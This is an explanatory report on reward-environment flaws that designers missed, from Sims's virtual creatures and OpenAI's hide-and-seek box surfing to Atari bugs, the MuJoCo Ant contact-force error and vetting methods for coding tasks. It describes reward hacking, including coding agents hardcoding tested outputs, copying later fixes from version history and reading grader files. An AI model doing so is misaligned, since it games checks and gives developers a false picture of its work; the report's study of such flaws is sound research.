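# Flaws that designers missed in human-built reinforcement-learning environments and benchmarks

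## What a training environment consists of and how its makers check it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program (the agent) by trial and reward. The agent acts, a second program (the grader) scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Nobody shows the agent how to do the task. It learns whatever raises the score, so the results depend heavily on how people design the scoring. Since the 1990s, researchers have trained agents in simulated bodies, in video games and, with language models, on real software projects. Many of these environments went into use with flaws their makers had missed, including bugs in the simulated physics, answers that the agent could find, graders that accepted wrong work, and tasks that nobody could complete.

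An environment is the task, simulated world or computer sandbox in which an agent acts, together with its grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for the research organisation Epoch AI, and found the boundary between "environment" and "task" fuzzy. An agent's training distribution is the whole set of environments and tasks on which it trains. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring agents. It differs from a training environment more in how it is used than in how it is built, since developers often reuse benchmarks for training or imitate them, and may copy their flaws in doing so. A rollout is one complete recorded attempt by an agent at a task.

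### One small task, taken apart

Suppose a Python library's median function returns wrong answers for lists of even length. An environment maker can turn this bug into a task. The task statement is the bug report: the function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and should return 2.5. The world is a sandbox, an isolated computer containing the library as it was before the fix. The grader is a set of tests, hidden from the agent, that call the function on various lists and compare the results with the correct ones. The makers also have a reference solution, which they treat as correct. In coding tasks, this is the original human fix, or "gold patch".

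Any of these parts can be wrong. The bug report may leave out something the hidden tests check. If the original programmer also made the function raise an error on an empty list, and the tests cover that case, an agent that fixes only the reported bug will fail. The sandbox may include the project's version history with the later repair in it, which the agent can copy. It may also lack a package that the tests need, in which case no agent can pass. If the only even-length list in the tests is the one from the bug report, an agent can add a line that recognises 1, 2, 3, 4 and returns 2.5, and leave the function otherwise broken. Programmers call it test special-casing when code recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem.

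An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the environment instead of by doing the task. Special-casing and copying the repair are both exploits. Reward hacking is an agent's use of exploits, whether it learned them in training or found them while attempting the task. A task is hackable if someone has shown at least one exploit that passes its grader.

### False passes and false rejections

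A false pass occurs when a grader accepts work that does not do the task, as with the special-cased median. A false rejection occurs when it refuses work that does, as with the honest repair that fails on the empty list. The copied repair is neither, because the copied code works and the tests are right to accept it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a checklist for benchmark makers, asks for both outcome validity, meaning that a positive result amounts to success at the task, and task validity, meaning that success at the task amounts to having the ability under test. When an answer leaks, outcome validity can still hold, but task validity is lost because an agent can succeed by copying.

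Grading errors can cancel out in a benchmark score. If an agent solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of correct work and passes a share a of incorrect work, the published score is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. When p is one half and both error rates are 20 per cent, the score is 50 per cent, which is correct even though one verdict in five is wrong. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound. False rejections also limit a perfect agent to a score of 1 − r, which the agent's makers may mistake for the limit of its ability.

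Flaws can do more damage in training than in a benchmark. An exploit that turns up in one attempt in a thousand moves a benchmark score by a tenth of a percentage point. In training, that attempt receives full reward, which makes the exploit more frequent, and it may become the agent's normal way of working. Rejecting correct attempts also harms training. Some common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and favour the better ones, as Barber and Denain explain, so the agent learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. If correct attempts fail only some of the time, the agent learns from noise. The company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), gives the example of physics questions that do not specify the value of gravitational acceleration. A model that uses 9.8 and one that uses 9.81 reason equally well but may get different rewards. Reflection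 also warns that impossible questions can lead to reward hacking.

Sometimes the reference solution itself is flawed. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes security tasks in which the agent must construct an input that triggers a particular bug. An established grading method accepts an input only if it crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. If the human repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the grader rejects it. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. According to the paper, either error "corrupts the training gradient", the direction in which training pushes the model.

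### What each kind of check can reveal

Vetting is any check of an environment before or during use. Reflection gives an unusually full account of its vetting. The company gathered several million tasks from open-source collections, vendors and its own generating programs, and kept nearly one million. Most makers use the same types of checks in some form, and the median task is a fair way to judge how much each type covers.

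Human reviewers can catch an unclear statement, or a test that demands something nobody asked for, without running anything. Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, relied heavily on such review. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on that work, reports that contributors spent thousands of hours building and reviewing hundreds of tasks. Bercovich writes that reviewers assigned at random to an earlier generation of the benchmark could tidy a submission, but that judging its underlying idea takes someone who could solve the task, and even a domain expert "can rarely certify that a task is correct". In a stricter form of review, the blind solve, a second person attempts the task without seeing the answer, and one success shows that the task is feasible. Makers now also use language models for much of the review. Reflection ran more than 15 such checks on each command-line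 task and used human experts to find where the model misjudged. Bercovich recalls a model that called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was under three metres tall.

Running the reference solution takes little effort and catches many basic faults, such as packages that will not install, tests that time out, and graders that reject the makers' own solution. For its command-line tasks, Reflection required the reference solution to earn a reward of 1.0 on all five runs. The median task would pass this check despite its flaw, because the original programmer's repair does raise the error on an empty list. The check tests only one solution, and the makers may have built the grader around it. Bercovich describes graders that their makers wrote to fit a single solution and that reject any other correct approach, as well as reference solutions that rely on facts an agent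 cannot know.

A trivial baseline is the opposite test. Reflection ran a script that does nothing and required a reward of 0.0, again five times out of five. This exposes a grader that rewards no work. A script that gives constant answers can also expose a grader that rewards guessing. (Reflection dropped mathematics questions whose answers were too often 0, 1 or π.) A baseline has to make about as little effort as the exploit it is meant to catch. The script that does nothing would not have caught the weak median tests, because the untouched function returns 3 and fails them.

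A deliberate attack is an attempt to pass a task without doing it. Reflection built an agent to do this, gave it a catalogue of known reward hacks, and removed every command-line task that it beat. Such an agent would probably find both the special-casing and the copied repair. It would not find the empty-list problem, because it looks for false passes rather than correct solutions that fail. To catch that kind of error in its software tasks, Reflection used a separate judge, which wrote an alternative correct solution where practical and checked whether the grader rejected it. A failed attack is also weak reassurance, because it shows only that this attacker, with this catalogue, found nothing. Reflection went on removing tasks when training runs turned up new hacks. Bercovich advises makers to rerun the normal solution after closing a loophole, because the fix can make the task impossible.

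The remaining check, reading rollouts, is the only one that examines what agents actually do. It can reveal errors of both kinds. A dozen failures on the same empty list would point to the missing sentence in the bug report, and a passing solution with 2.5 typed into it would show that the grader accepts a hardcoded answer. The difficulty is the number of rollouts. The audits in *Avalon-M1* (2026) took place every one to three days and covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each, across 147 environments, so programs did the first sorting. They searched for reads of the grader's files and for version-control commands that reached past the task's starting point. They also flagged large clusters of sessions with the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns some credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors reconstructed the submitted work and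 examined what it did. However, rollouts show only the exploits that some agent has already tried, so this check can't find them before the environment is running.

Some makers try to block exploits as well as detect them. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) cleans the sandbox before the attempt (for instance, by deleting version history), restricts commands and network access during it, and audits the recorded runs afterwards.

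### The belief about human design

Most writers on machine-generated environments assume that environments designed by people have been inspected in a way that generated ones have not, or something close to this, or they say things that suggest it. Few state it outright. The assumption is natural, because someone who writes a task by hand has at least read it. Handmade tasks are also expensive (several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000), so an extra hour of inspection looks affordable.

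Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) contrasts the usual "manual" route to general AI, in which researchers invent the parts and assemble them, with algorithms that would produce general AI by themselves, partly by generating their own training environments. Clune argued that building every environment by hand would be slow and expensive, and that the makers' own intelligence would limit the result. He conceded that the automatic route gives "less control" and that building AI piece by piece is likely safer, because people understand a machine better when they have built its parts. He did not claim that handmade environments are better inspected, and his remark that AI routinely surprises researchers with its strategies for optimising the objectives they give it counts, if anything, against that belief. His own environment generator, POET, makes obstacle courses for a simulated robot and has a built-in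 check that discards courses that are too hard or too easy for the current agents. The check only tests difficulty, so a course with a bug in its physics could pass it.

A year later, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) made the argument about control more precise in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They wrote that in ordinary directed training, the reward is nearly always a direct translation of what the designer wants. In open-ended search, where the system keeps producing new challenges and solutions, the reward is a guess about which pressures will eventually yield something good, and this makes the search harder to control. They too noted that agents optimise intuitive, human-designed objectives in undesirable ways. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever.

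In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) contrast systems that have an explicit, human-designed objective with systems in which the agent and environment both evolve. An evaluation of an evolving system may not hold later. This is a good reason to think that a fixed environment is easier to vet, since the result of a check stays valid. Sheth and colleagues do not say whether anyone has carried out such checks.

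Bercovich comes closest to stating the belief. He writes that a task with a full page of precise requirements is usually AI-generated, "with nobody auditing the specifics", and he wants humans to both write and review tasks. But he is arguing for a practice he thinks is too rare, and he also complains that human authors tend to prescribe the steps when they should describe the goal.

Machine-built environments can be checked too. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into environments, one AI agent builds each environment and a second audits it. The auditor is instructed to ignore all comments in the code, distrust the builder's screenshots, and assume that the builder is probably misleading it. A machine's audit may be a poor one, but it is still a check. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, quality does not divide neatly between human-made and machine-made tasks.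 Reflection rated vendors' tasks as high in quality but expensive, found that open-source ones needed extensive filtering, and relied increasingly on its own generated tasks, which improved as each round of use exposed faults. The report does not specify how many of the vendors' tasks people wrote by hand. It can also be hard to confirm that people wrote the tasks attributed to them. One researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain asked of the contractors who write tasks, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?"

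### What counts as a case

The belief that an environment has been vetted combines two claims, that people examined it and that their examination would have caught the flaws that matter. A flaw can count as evidence against the second claim only if it meets three conditions. First, the environment was already being used for training or to produce scores, since a bug caught before then shows that the vetting worked. Second, the makers did not know about the flaw. Third, agent behaviour or a later audit exposed it, so we know it existed. The second condition is the hardest to establish because makers seldom record what they failed to consider. The evidence is usually their own later account and what they did when they learned of the flaw.

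This report also excludes a large class of well-known examples in which the designers knew beforehand that the reward was a rough proxy for what they wanted. In the clearest of these, the designers created the mismatch on purpose. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) did this in one group of the small grid worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which it never sees. In one world the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step, and the shorter route pushes a box to a place from which the agent cannot move it back. R ignores the box, while R* deducts 5 or 10 points for leaving it there. An agent that takes the shorter route is exploiting a gap the designers already knew about.

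Many examples are less clear-cut, because every designer knows in a general way that rewards are imperfect, and a flaw counts as missed only if the designer didn't know of that specific flaw. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples of agents that satisfied the literal objective without doing what the designer intended, and they traced some to badly chosen rewards and others to simulator bugs. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face; the arm flipped the red block over. The designers presumably knew that height was only a proxy for stacking, so this is a doubtful example of a missed flaw. A better example is a simulated walker that hooks its legs together and slides along the ground. It depends on an error in the simulator's physics, the kind of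 detail that, as Krakovna and colleagues put it, "simply never occurred to the designer".

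## Simulated bodies that exploited errors in physics engines

Errors like the one behind the sliding walker go back at least to 1994, when Karl Sims bred a population of virtual creatures. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that applied torque at the joints. A program scored how well each creature swam, walked or jumped, copied the highest scorers with random changes, discarded the rest and repeated the cycle. The population improved through selection and no single creature learned from its reward, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Like reinforcement learning, though, it favors any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that exploits errors in the environment.

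*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes Sims's experience among 32 anecdotes gathered from researchers. Some of his trouble came from the score, which rewarded average speed over the ground and produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. The simulator's physics was correct in that case but wrong in two others.

### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

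When Sims evolved swimmers, some of them swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. They were exploiting errors in the integrator, the part of a physics engine that calculates where every body will be at the end of each small time step. Sims at first used the Euler method, the simplest integrator, which treats a body's current velocity and acceleration as constant for the whole step. A real body swinging away from its resting point slows down continuously, but the simulated one keeps its old speed until the step ends, so it travels slightly too far and the force pulling it back is then stronger than it should be.

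A mass on a spring shows how large the error is. Let the mass be 1, its position x, its velocity v and the frequency of its swing w, in radians per second, so that the spring accelerates it by −w²x. One Euler step of length h gives:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The energy of the mass is ½(v² + w²x²). If one puts the new values into this formula, the terms in xv cancel, which leaves:

new energy = (1 + (wh)²) × old energy

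The energy of a real frictionless spring stays constant, but in this simulation it grows at every step, wherever the mass is, so the errors never cancel.

Suppose the time step is a hundredth of a second. A part that swings once in about six seconds has wh = 0.01, and its energy grows by about 1 per cent in 100 steps, or one simulated second. A part that swings ten times as fast has wh = 0.1, and its energy grows about 2.7-fold in the same second. Over ten seconds, the length of Sims's trials on land, the slow part's energy grows by about 11 per cent and the fast part's grows about 21,000-fold.

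The error in slow movements is even harder to see in water. If drag slows the mass at a rate c, the average factor by which its energy changes per step becomes 1 − ch + (wh)². Below a frequency of √(c/h), drag removes more energy than the integrator adds, and the swing dies away as it would in a real pool. Above that frequency, the swing grows. A designer watching an ordinary swimmer coast to a halt therefore sees what he expects. Sims's creatures were jointed bodies with muscles, so the formula illustrates the kind of error he had but gives little indication of its size. Still, it is consistent with the remark by Lehman and colleagues that the method "worked well for typical motion".

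Sims had in effect assumed that his creatures would move at the speeds of animals. Selection favours the motions that score best, even if they are untypical, and those turned out to be the ones with the largest error. Shortening the time step would have been only a partial fix, because the energy grows by roughly w²h per second, and a creature can offset a halving of the step by twitching 1.4 times as fast. The integrator that Sims later used estimates the error at each step and shortens the step when the error is too large.

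Sims's jumping creatures exploited a separate bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. After Sims fixed both bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

### What other designers had assumed

Nick Cheney and his collaborators evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a rule of thumb that gave robots with fewer cells longer time steps, because the team assumed that small robots would stay stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps before the engine detected a collision, and the engine then pushed them out with a force that had no physical source. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team increased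 the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed the time-step rule.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected the problem to take many generations, so he was suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The best programs were braking so hard that the force on the aircraft became too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, which the grader scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt had presumably not guarded against this because a controller that tries to land a plane gently would never produce such a force.

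One of the best-known stories in the collection involves a similar mistake, though no simulated body or physics. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unbounded board. Most entries were conventional search programs, but one was an evolved neural network that could name coordinates over a very wide range. It won many games by immediately requesting a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Their programmers had assumed that moves would fall near the other pieces, as they would between players trying to make five in a row, but the rules didn't require this.

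William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied an energy model that Lehman and colleagues describe as "well-vetted". The search put every atom at the same point in space, which the model scored as very low in energy. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Experts had examined the model before the search, presumably on arrangements like those found in nature, and this did not reveal its errors on other arrangements.

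Developers who use someone else's physics engine also inherit its faults. The developers of NERO, a video game in which players train robots, found their robots wiggling up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the commercial engine the game was built on. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, also warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf engines.

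### What a collection of anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong, so the collection can't show what share of simulators have exploitable bugs. Asking for stories favours experiments that went wrong, but an unknown number of those never reached the organisers, who started the project because researchers usually fix such a bug and leave it out of the paper.

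Lehman and colleagues published the collection in *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its authors include the people who ran the experiments, which makes it better evidence than the hearsay it replaced. But some of them were recalling events from twenty years earlier, and only the designers can report whether they were surprised. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once it is known, and ask them to give the experimenters some leeway. That seems fair, though it would be easier to do if more of the anecdotes recorded what the designer had checked before the run. The anecdotes are still good evidence that competent people miss flaws of this kind, and of how that happens.

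### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) gives a fuller account. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine that many researchers use to simulate robots. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them; the seekers' reward was the reverse. The arena held boxes and ramps that agents could grab, move and lock in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

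After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had begun to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last stage, but at around 380 million games the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto it, and riding the box to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. It depended on two rules that look harmless separately. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't touching the ground, and it could grab an object, which tied the two together. A seeker on top of a box could therefore grab the box and push itself forward, taking the box along. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because their feet push the crate back as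 hard as they push themselves forward.

Bowen Baker said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that the team had not expected box surfing, which makes it a fairly clear case of a flaw that the designers missed. Surfing first appeared about 270 million games after the stage that the team had thought was the last. Had they stopped at that stage, they would have released the same environment with no sign that anything was wrong. Their running statistics would not have helped much, because surfing only slightly increased how far boxes moved.

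Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed three more behaviours from OpenAI's announcement of the work. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. OpenAI did not say when in training these behaviours appeared. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

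To stop agents from running away, Baker and colleagues gave a penalty of 10, ten times the largest ordinary reward, to those that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. They left box surfing in, and the hiders eventually countered it by locking every box before building their shelter, a habit that emerged after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine. Surfing and the defence against it are the last two of the six stages of strategy that the team reports. The team also used the number of stages to measure success when testing how much randomness the environment needed. In their closing discussion, they also list surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited, and call for methods of generating environments without such behaviour. This matters when interpreting the six stages as evidence of increasingly clever tool use, because two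 of them depend on a force that could not exist.

In a variant of the game, a penalty delayed an exploit but did not prevent it. Seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it, and the researchers hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in. The designers had immobilised the seekers for that phase but had not prevented other agents from moving them. This variant had its own penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer wall, which applied only after the preparation phase. When the team removed the penalty, the trick emerged after half as much training. When they extended it to the whole game, the trick took twice as long to emerge, and the hiders learned to push the seekers with a long box while staying near the centre.

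### A bug that gave agents no advantage

In all these cases agents behaved oddly because exploiting the error raised their scores. An error that can't raise scores produces no odd behaviour to notice, so it is unlikely to reach a collection of surprising stories. Lehman and colleagues include a near-exception. In 1996 David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm after a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot. But evolution took five times as long as in earlier experiments, which led the researchers to watch the arm and find the fault. Without earlier runs for comparison, they might have concluded that the task was hard.

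A longer-lived error of this kind affected some of the most widely used environments in reinforcement learning, the MuJoCo locomotion tasks in OpenAI's Gym library, which the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. One of them, Ant, rewards a four-legged robot for moving forward. At each step the agent received 111 numbers, of which 27 described the robot's positions and velocities and 84 were supposed to describe the contact forces on its body. In June 2019 a user, pratikac, reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that those 84 were always zero, and pointed out that they shouldn't all be zero when the robot is standing on the ground. The fault appeared with version 2.0 of MuJoCo and also affected Humanoid, a two-legged task. The maintainers responded by keeping to the older version of the engine.

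The problem persisted because later installation instructions sent users to a newer version of MuJoCo. *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, February 2022) reported that 10 million random steps produced no non-zero forces, while the same kind of test on MuJoCo 1.5 did produce them. The error was therefore still reaching users more than two and a half years after the first report. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Ant*, still warns of it in version 3 and earlier of the environment, which the maintainers have kept so that others can reproduce old research.

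The effect on the reward was probably small. Ant deducts 0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, with each force limited to between −1 and 1. One of the 14 bodies in the simulation is the world itself, whose forces are always zero, so at most 78 values count and the deduction is at most 0.039 per step. A robot earns 1 per step for staying upright. With all forces at zero, the new engine deducted nothing, so the same robot scored slightly higher than on the old one. The missing observations may matter more. One participant in the discussion that pratikac started worried that papers using the new engine could rank two training methods in the opposite order from papers using the old one. Another replied that comparisons remained valid within one version but were pointless across versions. Nobody in the discussion established whether any published ranking had changed.

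Hardly any of the usual checks would have caught this error, because the task was solvable, the grader rewarded roughly the right thing, and a recording of a trained Ant would show a robot walking. A user exposed the error by printing the observations.

Version 4 of the environment fixed the contact forces but turned them off by default, because a comparison had seemed to show that agents did worse with them. A user noticed that the two sides of the comparison had used different reward functions, and a maintainer conceded in December 2022 that the original justification was wrong. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of the bug report, includes the exchange. Version 5 turned the forces on by default. Its announcement, Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, estimates that "hundreds if not thousands" of papers have used these tasks, and lists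 further corrections. One was to a robot whose left foot had a friction of 1.9 and whose right foot had 0.9. An agent can learn to walk on such feet, and someone watching it may notice only a slight limp.

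## Atari and other video games whose bugs became sources of reward

Commercial video games seemed less likely to have unnoticed flaws than the MuJoCo tasks, which researchers had built for one another and few people outside the field had examined. Professional developers had written the games, companies had sold them, and many people had played them for years before anyone trained an agent on them. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave agents access to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. By 2017 most publications in reinforcement learning were using it, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

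*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gave another reason to trust the games, which is that they are "free of experimenter's bias" because an independent party developed them. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim and still calls Atari the field's primary benchmark. Independent development does protect against a researcher who shapes a task, perhaps unwittingly, to suit his own algorithm, but it doesn't show that the score is a sound reward. The developers presumably tested their games on people, who get bored with pointless loops and don't play for billions of frames.

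The environment also contains more than the game. The original program runs on Stella, software that emulates the console's hardware. At each step, the Arcade Learning Environment, a further layer on top of Stella, gives the agent the picture on the screen, takes a joystick action and runs the game forward, usually by four frames. The reward is the change in the score, so a rise from 400 to 425 gives a reward of 25. The rewards over a whole game add up to its final score, which is also the usual measure of the agent's performance. An error in any of the layers can change the reward, but human players had tried out only the game itself.

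### Q\*bert's blinking platforms

In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player finishes a level by changing them all without being caught. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with a "canonical evolution strategy", a very simple algorithm from the 1970s. The algorithm takes a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, makes 798 randomly altered copies and lets each play one game. It then averages the 50 best copies, giving the higher scorers more weight, and repeats the process from the result. Like Sims's method, it works by selection, but it uses the same environment and reward as reinforcement learning on these games.

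When the team watched the trained agents, they found two strategies in Q\*bert that nobody had intended. In the first, the agent collects some points, waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for a new one, so it can keep repeating the cycle without exploiting a bug.

The second strategy does use a bug. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game doesn't advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly 1 million before the time limit.

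Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the training three times and had each resulting agent play 30 evaluation games. The best agent averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, and the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The team's reimplementation of a newer evolution strategy from OpenAI averaged 12,775 at best. The agent that had discovered the bug could not always trigger it, even though its games differed only in the number of idle steps at the start, which was at most 30. It scored just under a million in eight games and far lower in the other 22, so its average probably resembles none of its scores. Someone comparing the averages would conclude that the old algorithm was 20 times better at Q\*bert. This problem affects the paper's overall comparison less, because that comparison used a rank test, in which a score of a million counts for no more than any other score that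 beats the rival's.

It is unclear whether anyone already knew of the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the game fails to advance "for a reason unknown to us". Five months earlier, Machado and colleagues had mentioned that agents can exploit bugs in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, citing a private communication from Ziyu Wang. Neither paper establishes that this was the same bug.

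The cause is uncertain too. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, saying the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", though he did not know the home version's code. In a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), one player recalled seeing the same thing once on a real console. That would put the fault in the game rather than the emulator, but a single recollection is thin evidence. Another player suggested, without having reproduced it, that an enemy ends up below the bottom row and the game keeps writing its position over the timer that should end the level.

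### The returning key in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores chambers and collects keys and treasure. Rewards are so rare that random play earns one about once in half a million steps. To get around this, Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent from one recorded game, played with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent first started near the end of the recording and only had to match the score from there. Whenever at least 20 per cent of its attempts did so, the starting point moved back a little, until the agent was playing the whole game. It scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording. Most of its game followed the recording, but at one point a key reappeared and the agent took a different route.

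Salimans and Chen's team gave two explanations for the key's reappearance. The description of their published code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), says that the agent learned "to exploit a flaw in the emulator". Their paper, published in December 2018, calls the reappearance "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explains that the key returns after enough time has passed. The paper is later and more specific, so the key probably returns under the game's normal rules, and the researchers were wrong to believe it did not. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) also treats the returning key as normal, though it cites Salimans and Chen for this. None of these sources describes a test on an original console, which would settle the matter.

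Montezuma's Revenge has real bugs, including one that lets an agent collect points indefinitely. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* reports that this bug, in a room with a rolling skull, had gone undocumented in the 42 years since the game's release in 1984. If the agent jumps from a rope to the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key later returns to the first room, where the agent can pick it up and repeat the process.

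Players already knew about another bug, but it remained in the environment. *Go-Explore* (2019), which presents a search method for games with rare rewards, reports 57 runs that solved the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 51 of them, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug called the "treasure room curse". The game archive Atarimania lists what appears to be the same trick as a tip on its page for the game. A player who keeps pushing against the right side of the treasure room until the music stops can collect treasure without limit but can never leave.

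The software around the game had errors too, and *First return, then explore* (2020) describes two. The game's score counter rolls over when it passes 1 million, and the Arcade Learning Environment recorded the drop as a reward of minus 1 million. An agent approaching the human record of 1.2 million would have received this penalty, but no earlier agent had scored high enough to reveal the problem. The other error, absent from the original game, keeps a player on its last life from reaching the next level.

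### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator reproduces this, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of joystick moves, without using the screen.

Machado and colleagues, several of whom had created the Arcade Learning Environment, used a program called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried along with their rewards, replays the best one, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. The environment's creators presumably knew that the console was deterministic but had missed how far an agent could get by memorising alone.

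Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the controls slightly unreliable:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. At the next frame, the environment carries out the new action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous one with probability 0.25.
3. If it repeated the previous action, it draws again at the following frame, and so on until the new action gets through.
4. The agent can replace its choice at its next decision, even if the earlier choice never took effect.

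The delay is usually short. For an agent that decides every four frames, the chance that a new action misses all four is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 per cent. But small delays ruin a memorised sequence, because an agent that replays it does not respond to the screen and so cannot correct for a late move. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

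Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from the screen. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
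| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute appeared to play Asterix and Space Invaders better than DQN until sticky actions were added. It then scored lower than DQN in every game, while DQN's own scores barely changed.

Many researchers had instead been starting each game with a random number of idle steps. Machado and colleagues objected that everything after the start remains deterministic, so an agent can still exploit a bug that needs exact timing. Their example was Q\*bert. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used idle starts, and their agent found such a bug. Sticky actions would probably have made that bug harder to trigger, since a different start was enough to prevent it in most games.

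Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent dropped from 74,500 points to about 10,000 when they tested it with sticky actions. They note that such disturbances also lower human players' scores, though by less. *Go-Explore*'s results first appeared without sticky actions. Irpan (2018) thought retraining the final stage with them would easily fix this, but he was more concerned that the search stage relied on a deterministic game or on the ability to restart from any saved position.

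### When the score is the stated goal

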